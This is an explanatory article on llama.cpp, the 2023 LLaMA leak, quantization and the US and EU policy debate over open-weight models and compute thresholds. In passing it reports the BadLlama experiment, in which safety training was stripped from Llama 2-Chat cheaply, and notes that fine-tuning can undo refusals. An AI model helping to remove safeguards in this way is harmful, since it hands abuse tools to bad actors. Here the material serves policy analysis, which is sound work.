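# llama.cpp and the policy debate over open-weight AI models

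## How llama.cpp put a leaked model on ordinary computers in 2023

llama.cpp is a free, open-source program that runs large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov, an engineer in Sofia, Bulgaria, published the first version on 10 March 2023. A week earlier someone had leaked the files of LLaMA, a model that Meta meant for approved researchers only, and with Gerganov's program a laptop owner could run it. People who argue over whether governments should restrict downloadable models have appealed to that ease of use ever since, often without naming the program.

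A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and anyone who has the weights file can do it. The model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each from the weights and the text so far. Most people use a hosted model, sending questions over the internet to a company that keeps the weights on its servers. A local model is stored and runs on a machine the user controls.

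An open-weight model has weights that are published for anyone to download. The term applies wherever the model runs, including on a company's servers. LLaMA was an unusual case in March 2023 because its weights were available to everyone against its developer's wishes.

### The release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered it under a noncommercial licence and promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Much of the interest came from the models' small size. In his own *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the Meta researchers' claim that the 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor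 (GPU).

Meta's control over access lasted about a week. A 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. (Two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak that June.) By 4 March one downloader had the 7B model running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. That much memory required an expensive graphics card, and Meta's own code ran only on Nvidia hardware.

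Gerganov's *llama.cpp* (2023) ran LLaMA without a graphics card. It used the computer's main processor and needed no other software libraries. In the README, the introductory page that comes with the code, Gerganov gave the main aim as running LLaMA "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". Gerganov wrote that the program "was hacked in an evening", and the time stamps in an early copy run from 20:56 to 23:46 on 10 March. Only the 7B model worked at that point, its text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens, and Gerganov did not yet know how much the compression hurt quality.

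Gerganov did not train or leak LLaMA. According to the README, users had to obtain the original weights themselves, and the whole code repository was 358 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth the size of the smallest compressed model. The program worked the same way for researchers with Meta's approval as for people who had downloaded the weights through BitTorrent. Without llama.cpp, LLaMA would still have circulated among people with large graphics cards.

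### Fitting the model into memory

Meta's weights took 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. In the first 4-bit format of llama.cpp it worked like this:

1. Divide the weights into blocks of 32.
2. In each block, find the weight farthest from zero and divide its size by 7. The result is the block's scale.
3. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. The answer lies between −7 and 7, so it fits in 4 bits.
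4. Store the 32 small numbers together with the scale.
5. During inference, multiply each small number by the scale to get back roughly the original weight.

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.06 and −0.70. The largest in size, −0.70, sets the scale at 0.10. The stored numbers are 4, −1, 1 and −7, and the recovered weights are 0.40, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.70. Rounding changes no weight by more than half the scale. The blocks are small because one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale.

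The scale also takes space. Thirty-two weights at 4 bits take 128 bits, and a 32-bit scale brings the block to 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. Later versions used a 16-bit scale, which gives 4.5 bits per weight. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. LLaMA 65B at 16 bits needs 65 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 130 GB.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 5 bits | At 4.5 bits |
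|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.74 billion | 13.5 GB | 4.2 GB | 3.8 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 130 GB | 41 GB | 37 GB |

("7B" is a rounded name. The layer sizes in Gerganov's first log add up to 6.74 billion weights.)

The model size in the log matches the calculation for the small model. It is listed as 4,017 MB, which is 4.2 GB because the program counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. The program set aside another 512 MB as working memory for the text being processed. An ordinary laptop had enough memory for both. The reduction mattered more for the 65B model, which shrank from 130 GB, twice the memory of a 64 GB MacBook, to 41 GB. Gerganov noted in the README that such a machine should be able to run it "in theory". In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7B model on a laptop on the night of the release and the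 13B model, in a file of just under 8 GB, the next morning.

By late 2023 the program offered formats from 2 to 8 bits per weight, according to a README preserved by ecosyste.ms. Using fewer bits shrinks current models too. In April 2026 Willison ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from a 16.8 GB file instead of the original 55.6 GB. In *llamafile v0.10.5*, Mozilla.ai describes a more drastic version that restricts every weight to −1, 0 or +1. This takes about 1.58 bits per weight and shrinks the model to around 6 GB, reportedly with most of its quality intact.

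A model that fits in memory can still run slowly. The processor has to read every weight from memory to produce each token, and when it serves one person, it does so little arithmetic on each weight that the reading takes most of the time. The top speed in tokens per second is therefore roughly the memory bandwidth (the gigabytes a chip can read per second) divided by the size of the model in gigabytes.

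In August 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, with the M2 chip in a MacBook, in a comment that appears in Willison's *28 posts tagged "llama-cpp"*. The A100 has about 200 times the computing power but only about 20 times the memory bandwidth (1,935 GB per second against 100). Because bandwidth limits the speed for a single user, the MacBook should be about 20 times slower, not 200. At 100 GB per second, the 4.2 GB model can produce at most 24 tokens per second, the 13.5 GB original 7, and the compressed 65B model between 2 and 3. Quantization therefore made the model faster as well as smaller. Gerganov's first log shows 54.5 milliseconds per token, or about 18 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. A data centre gets more out of its chips by answering many users with each pass through the weights.

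A model runs much more slowly on a machine without enough memory to hold it. On 12 March 2023 the developer Artem Andreenko got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. The model did not quite fit, so the machine had to keep moving weights in and out of memory. Many newer models ease the bandwidth limit by using only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights, but the full file still takes up 807 GB.

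### What a provider can no longer do

A company that hosts a model can log what people ask, search the logs for abuse, and close accounts. It can change what the model refuses to do, for every user at once, by retraining it or by filtering questions and answers, and it can withdraw the model altogether. All of this depends on traffic passing through the company's servers. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer sees no questions and has no accounts to close. A retrained version reaches only the people who choose to download it, and existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original.

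The day after llama.cpp appeared, Willison wrote that companies such as OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" through their limited control over how people used their models, and that now "even those controls are gone". Willison listed spam, romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalization as harms, but was not worried about a laptop model taking over the world.

Developers keep some influence over how a model is used, because they can attach a licence, as Meta did, and train the model to refuse certain requests before they release it. But users can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Meta had not trained LLaMA to hold conversations or to refuse anything, so users had no such training to undo.

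Meta lost these powers when the model leaked, a week before llama.cpp existed. Gerganov's program greatly increased the number of people who could use the leaked file.

### The Google memo

The MacBook result reached a wider audience through a leaked Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it for the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 May 2023, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. An anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server, and Patel and Ahmad had verified that it was genuine. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the memo had been posted inside Google in early April. The leaked version must be slightly later, since its timeline runs to 15 April.

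Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors, because outsiders building on the leaked LLaMA were improving it faster and more cheaply than either company could. The timeline has a separate entry for Gerganov's work, headed "Now It's Fast", which describes it as the first method without a GPU that was "fast enough to be practical". The entry is dated 18 March, eight days after Gerganov published the code. Andreenko's Raspberry Pi run came two days after the release, but the entry's later date makes the run look like a forerunner of llama.cpp.

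Sernau warned Google that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was as good, and advised the company to publish the weights of some small models. The memo also discussed misuse. Google and OpenAI were keeping tight control over how people used their models, Sernau wrote, but "this control is a fiction" because anyone with "unsanctioned purposes" could pick a freely available model instead.

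The MacBook run supports part of that, because it showed that running a capable model had become cheap. Sernau's evidence that improving one had also become cheap was LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. It had brought the cost of some projects down to between $100 and $300. Most of these projects started from weights that Meta had already trained on at least a trillion tokens, and neither result made that initial training cheap for an individual. So control was a fiction only for models no more capable than the best one whose weights had got out. How capable that model was in spring 2023 is open to doubt. Sernau thought the best open models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", but called the method behind one claim of parity "suspect" and conceded that ChatGPT kept a slight edge in a test with human judges.

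### Gerganov's aims and the program's reach

Gerganov's public remarks have been about engineering. Besides the MacBook goal, a spring 2023 README in a copy of *llama.cpp* includes the sentence "This project is for educational purposes" and a warning not to judge the models by their output in this program. The ambition had grown by February 2026, when Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Their joint announcement promised to work towards "making llama.cpp ubiquitous and readily available everywhere" (quoted at length in Willison (2026), *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face.

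Willison's *9 posts tagged "georgi-gerganov"* includes two comments from 2026 in which Gerganov discusses local models for coding. In March, Gerganov warned people trying them as coding assistants that what they saw was very probably "still broken in some subtle way", because different groups build the many parts between the user's request and the result. In June, Gerganov called Qwen3.6-27B "a very capable local model for coding tasks" after using it almost daily for six weeks, though only on small jobs. Neither comment addresses regulation, so they don't show whether Gerganov thinks governments should restrict open weights.

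llama.cpp began as an evening's work and is now infrastructure. On 13 November 2026, the project team published version 1.0.0, the first with a formal promise to signal any change that would break other software (ggml-org, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, 2026). The team made the promise because so many applications now depend on the program, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). llama.cpp supports more than 150 variants of model design, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Arm and IBM help with hardware support. Version 1.1.1 followed within three weeks and added newer models such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, as Local Model Watch reported in *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026).

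Users can install llama.cpp with one typed command, and the available models include some from companies that mainly sell hosted ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, is a 12 GB download that ran at about 82 tokens per second on Willison's MacBook. The official llama.cpp website shows about 123,500 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. Nobody knows how many people run the program, which according to the website has "no telemetry", meaning that it does not report back on its use.

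## From the Senate's letter to Meta to the Commerce Department's consultation, 2023 to 2024

On 6 June 2023, three months after Gerganov published llama.cpp, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking the company to account for the LLaMA leak. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

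The letter was part of a wider inquiry into AI. In May the subcommittee had heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus, as the Office of Senator Josh Hawley noted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). At further AI hearings, it heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on 25 July, and from William Dally of Nvidia on 12 September.

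### The senators' case

In the U.S. Senate letter (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley conceded that access to the whole model lets outsiders find and fix its flaws and do research that is harder on closed systems such as GPT-4. They also acknowledged that open models could help stop a few large firms from dominating AI.

The senators wrote that, "at least at this stage of technology's development", companies can update and control hosted models more effectively when people abuse them, whereas LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". Willison had made much the same point the day after llama.cpp appeared. The senators mentioned that people had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud, and they did not claim that hosting prevents abuse.

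The senators illustrated the difference with one request, for a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused to write the note, but LLaMA wrote it and also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators did not give the number of attempts or the version of either model.

This comparison is weaker evidence against openness than it looks. LLaMA complied because Meta had not trained it to refuse, and a developer can add that training and still publish the weights. Openness does let users undo the training, but the senators did not discuss that weakness.

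The misuse the senators could document was mild compared with the crimes they feared. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Stanford University had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave incorrect information and troubling responses. Stanford could do this because it hosted the chatbot.

The senators put nine numbered questions to Meta and asked for answers by 15 June. The main ones were:

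- What risk assessments had Meta made before the release, and how had it chosen the researchers who got access?
- What had it done since the leak to limit the damage, for instance by tracking the model's spread and use or sending takedown notices?
- What had it done during and after training to prevent abuse?
- Had it considered keeping the weights and giving researchers access through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a hosted model?
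- Did it have a policy on which models to withhold from the public, based for example on their abilities or their size?

The senators mentioned BitTorrent and many kinds of misuse, but not llama.cpp or the hardware a user would need. They wrote that the leak had made LLaMA available to "anyone, anywhere in the world". BitTorrent had made the file that widely available, but people with ordinary laptops also needed a program that could run it. Mentioning one would have strengthened the senators' case. Their question about an API came closest to the issue, since people who use a model through an API never receive the weights and cannot run it themselves.

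### Replies to the letter

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, called the letter part of a "politics of intimidation" in an interview with VentureBeat. He said the senators were telling Meta to reconsider, with an unspoken "or else", though they were not announcing regulation. He expected lawmakers to next pressure companies that host open models or do business with their developers, and so regulate open source without passing a law.

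The letter's text partly supports Thierer. Blumenthal and Hawley phrased everything as a request, but they reminded Zuckerberg that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was already under a Federal Trade Commission consent decree. The letter did not change Meta's course. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it and told staff that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". The following week VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Reuters reported the commercial release of Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter. Thierer's prediction was mainly about other companies, though, so Meta's persistence does not show whether he was right.

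Other experts told VentureBeat that LLaMA added little to what people could already do. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, pointed out that it was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also wasn't dramatically bigger than a model with 20 billion weights that a volunteer collective had already published. An institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a better model with 40 billion weights, so Manning thought withholding LLaMA would have made little difference.

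Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said that spammers had much cheaper ways of writing messages. Prakash had a stake in the matter, as co-founder of a company working on an open reproduction of LLaMA. But like Manning, Prakash was comparing the model with its alternatives, and a year later the Commerce Department based its analysis on that comparison.

### The Commerce Department asks the public

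On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) and required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights and report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, handled the work.

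The order confined the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. NTIA set the minimum at 10 billion weights. This excluded models with 7 or 8 billion, the size that runs most comfortably on a laptop, though a well-equipped MacBook could run some models above the minimum.

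NTIA (2024) opened the consultation on 21 February. It asked how the risks and benefits of open-weight models compare with those of closed models, and whether the government should support or restrict the availability of open weights. NTIA said in its Federal Register notice (2024) that people could fine-tune open-weight models with "widely available computing", and warned that anyone with the weights might remove a model's safeguards. NTIA (2024) reported in April that it had received 332 written comments.

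Several commenters quoted in the resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), based their arguments on people's ability to run models on their own hardware. Hugging Face wrote that developers had adapted open-weight models to run on "individual GPUs and even CPUs", which reduced costs and dependence on cloud companies, and cited llama.cpp and Mozilla's llamafile as evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, noted that Mistral 7B, a French model, was small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone without a cloud provider. CDT also wanted NTIA to compare large open models with small ones that carried similar risks, because controlling the spread of small models "would be much harder if not impossible".

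OpenAI, by contrast, treated local inference as a risk. Together with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, OpenAI wrote, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, argued more generally that nobody can reverse a release and that monitoring a model afterwards is difficult. The Alliance for Trust in AI doubted that local use was so easy, since running and modifying large or advanced models still involved "significant barriers".

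OpenAI gave the most concrete example on either side. NTIA replied that the hackers in that example had chosen closed models, which suggested that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. This reply is limited because OpenAI described its models as the leading ones of their time, so the hackers may have accepted the risk of detection to get better software. They would have less reason to accept that risk if an open model were just as good.

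llama.cpp appears only once in the report, in the endnote that quotes Hugging Face. The note supports a passage on market concentration, so the program entered the official record as evidence about competition and not about safety. NTIA did not discuss consumer hardware as a subject of its own. It mentioned personal computers on a single page, where it noted that people could already make deepfake videos on them and might someday train highly capable models on them too. "Local" machines get more attention, as both an advantage and a danger of open weights.

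### Marginal risk

NTIA did not try to decide whether open models were dangerous in absolute terms. It looked for their marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what people can already do. To count as marginal, an effect had to pass three comparisons:

- **Closed models.** The effect must differ in size between open models and closed ones of the same class.
- **Other technology.** It must be greater than the effect of search engines, other non-AI tools and AI models too small for the order's definition.
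- **Earlier releases.** It must come from future open models, over and above those already in circulation.

Suppose a new open model with 70 billion weights writes convincing phishing emails. Its release adds marginal risk only if it makes phishing easier or more effective than any hosted model, or any small model that people already run on laptops, does. Manning and Prakash had argued similarly about LLaMA.

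Under this test, the models that people run at home become part of the baseline. As they improve, a new large release adds less to that baseline, and the case for restricting it weakens even if the total harm is growing. NTIA partly recognized this problem. It warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another, and it wanted governments to manage the risks of both.

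Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the executive order, fell below the size limit in the order's definition but beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. At 4.5 bits per weight, the new model takes up 4.5 GB and the old one about 39 GB, so some of the ability that had required an expensive machine now fitted on an ordinary laptop. NTIA concluded that officials should also look at what models can do, because any numerical limit may go out of date.

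NTIA wrote that, as of July 2024, no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than internet sources did. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, though phishing and other forms of deception looked like the most significant near-term danger.

NTIA's firmest finding of added risk concerned sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Open image generators let people produce these cheaply and in large numbers, and NTIA judged this worse than what closed models or older tools allowed. NTIA pointed out that a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered one of the models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only 860 million weights. The finding concerned image generators, whereas the debate over llama.cpp has been about language models.

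### Local use as a benefit and a risk

NTIA counted ease of local use on both sides, at one point within a single paragraph. Users who run inference on their own machines do not have to share data with the developer, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance. For the same reason, local use "limits the capacity to monitor model use and misuse". Other features of open weights that matter to local users had a similar double effect:

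| Feature | Benefit according to NTIA | Risk according to NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Data stays with the user | Confidentiality | Developers cannot see misuse |
| Running costs are low, and the model works with a poor network connection | Small firms can compete more easily | Hostile states can more easily use the model in military and intelligence work |
| Users can alter the model | They can add safeguards suited to a particular job | They can remove the developer's safeguards |
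| Nobody can recall the weights | Firms keep access and can change suppliers freely | A harmful release is permanent |

NTIA cited BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. The experiment showed, as the senators' comparison of ChatGPT and LLaMA had not, that an open model trained to refuse harmful requests might stop refusing them after its release.

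Some developers accepted from the start that they could not take back their weights after release. In December 2023, the French company Mistral AI officially released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which people had earlier used to spread LLaMA against Meta's wishes.

NTIA noted, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, so size affects how well takedown requests work. Quantization makes these requests less effective because it lets people run larger models without a data centre. NTIA mentioned quantization as a way to customise models, save money and make them more efficient, but did not connect it with takedown requests.

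### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It announced its choice on 30 July 2024 under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" (NTIA, 2024). The report was more reserved than the headline, as NTIA recommended monitoring and found that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

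Restrictions might keep dangerous tools from terrorists and rival states, but they would also slow safety research and could push investment and talent abroad. They would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters believed that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights, as some courts had held for software code. NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified. However, only promoting openness would leave the government less able to understand new risks or respond to them.

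NTIA wanted the government to monitor risks by testing leading models, including closed ones, and tracking signs of danger in the wider world. This did not include watching what people do with models, which is largely impossible when the models run locally. For each risk, officials would set thresholds in advance and decide which responses to consider if a model crossed them.

In an appendix, NTIA works through an example in which a model helps someone make a weapon. Officials use a grid of two factors, how much expertise the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the task takes a specialised doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, officials do nothing. If an average adult could do it with materials from those same suppliers, they consider restricting open weights and access to closed models. If the materials are easier to buy, they can also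 consider controlling the materials. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

NTIA acknowledged a weakness in the plan. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release, when nobody could take the weights back. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. It called the time between a new ability's appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one the "policymaking runway", and advised the government to monitor its length, since restrictions work best before an open model has the ability.

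Commenters disagreed about how long open models would take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Before open models caught up, officials would have to test the closed model, agree on a response and put it into law. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. If an open model were the first to gain a dangerous ability, officials would have no time to prepare.

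## Training-compute thresholds and models that run at home, 2023 to 2026

NTIA wanted officials to look at what models can do. Most lawmakers instead chose training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), which a developer can calculate before training begins. A developer whose model passes a set amount, called a compute threshold, has to report on it, test it or publish safety plans. These requirements don't depend on what hardware people need to run the finished model, which can look like a serious omission now that capable models run on laptops.

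### Whom the laws bind

| Law | Threshold | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Companies developing the models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Developers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
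| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the executive order, companies had to notify the government about large training runs, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26 by July 2024. President Trump rescinded the order six months later (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

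The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and some models had already crossed it when the Act became law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

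People who run a copy at home have none of these duties. The Act regulates some users of AI systems but exempts personal, non-professional use. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and quantizing a model takes a tiny fraction of that.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new model above the threshold. Larger companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing weights counts as a release because the term includes letting others copy or modify the model. But the security measures in the plan cover only unreleased weights, and people who download a model have no obligations to the state. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious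 safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

California's vetoed bill dealt with downloaded copies more directly than any of the laws that passed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a covered model or its "derivatives" from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies altered without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, so a quantized copy of a covered model running in llama.cpp would have counted as one.

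A fine-tuned copy also remained a derivative of the original unless someone used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune it. It then became a new covered model, and the person who fine-tuned it took on a developer's duties. BadLlama, which removed a model's safety training for less than $200, would have fallen far below those limits. A company planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers could cheaply do to them.

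The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers feared they would have to switch off copies they had already given away, which is impossible. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the clause to cover only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A copy on someone else's laptop was exempt from shutdown, though the developer still had to take reasonable care before releasing the weights.

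### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

C = 6ND

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the compute in FLOP. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

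Meta trained LLaMA 65B on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 65 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1/18 of the EU threshold and 1/180 of the American one. The table also includes four later open-weight models with published token counts.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU threshold | File at 4.5 bits per weight |
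|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5% | 37 GB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8% | 39 GB |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 4.5 GB |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 18% | 4.6 GB |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | 18 GB |

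Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took more than three times as much compute to train as LLaMA 65B, yet its file is an eighth of the size. Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of weights, so developers can use a lot of compute to train a small model. With 51 trillion training tokens instead of 36 trillion, Qwen3-32B would have crossed the EU threshold and still fitted on a 32 GB gaming card.

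Llama 3 8B took a similar amount of compute to train as the older Llama 2 70B and beat it on a number of benchmarks. A limit based on size would have treated the two models very differently, which shows why legislators might prefer one based on compute.

The formula covers only pre-training, the main training run. The EU and California also count later stages such as fine-tuning. In 2024, Heim and Koessler opposed counting these stages, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute and many people might do it.

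### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) centers on whether a certain amount of compute marks a change in risk. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimated their ability to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She noted that no model in use met the executive order's criteria, and concluded that thresholds as then implemented were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

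Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. A year later, though, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing, so a badly placed threshold burdens them less.

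Better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The two-year figure is well under the EU threshold and not far above the estimate for Qwen3-8B. The trend is an average across many benchmarks, so it can't be used to predict a date for any particular dangerous ability.

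Developers can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the output of a large "teacher". The student's 6ND does not include the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba used its larger Qwen3 models to teach Qwen3-8B to reason, and reported that this took about a tenth of the processor time that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would have needed.

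Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a distilled model could stay below 10^25 FLOP while nearly matching its teacher, though the EU can classify models on other grounds. New York's legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, all of Qwen3-8B's pre-training would have cost around $1.2 million.

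Users can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways a model's risk can change without more training. Someone with a slow home computer can do this by leaving a model running overnight.

Quantization poses a different problem for laws based on training compute, because it lets many more people run a model without changing the compute used to train it. LLaMA 65B, for example, has the same training compute and is no more capable after someone compresses it to fit on a MacBook.

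*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. That incentive is probably weak, since companies already save money by training more efficiently.

### Leading models below the threshold

By December 2026, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP looked high even for some of the best hosted models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released that year had used less compute than that. Some of the models below the threshold had set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In an earlier note, which Willison reposted in March 2025, the academic Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude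 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. backslashN feared that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous projects. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" did not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute, and that whether the worry was justified depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities required.

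SB 53 applies to a company once it has trained a single model using more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic would remain covered if its largest models exceeded that threshold. But the law requires a transparency report only for each model above the threshold. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 do not need one. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

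### A filter for developers

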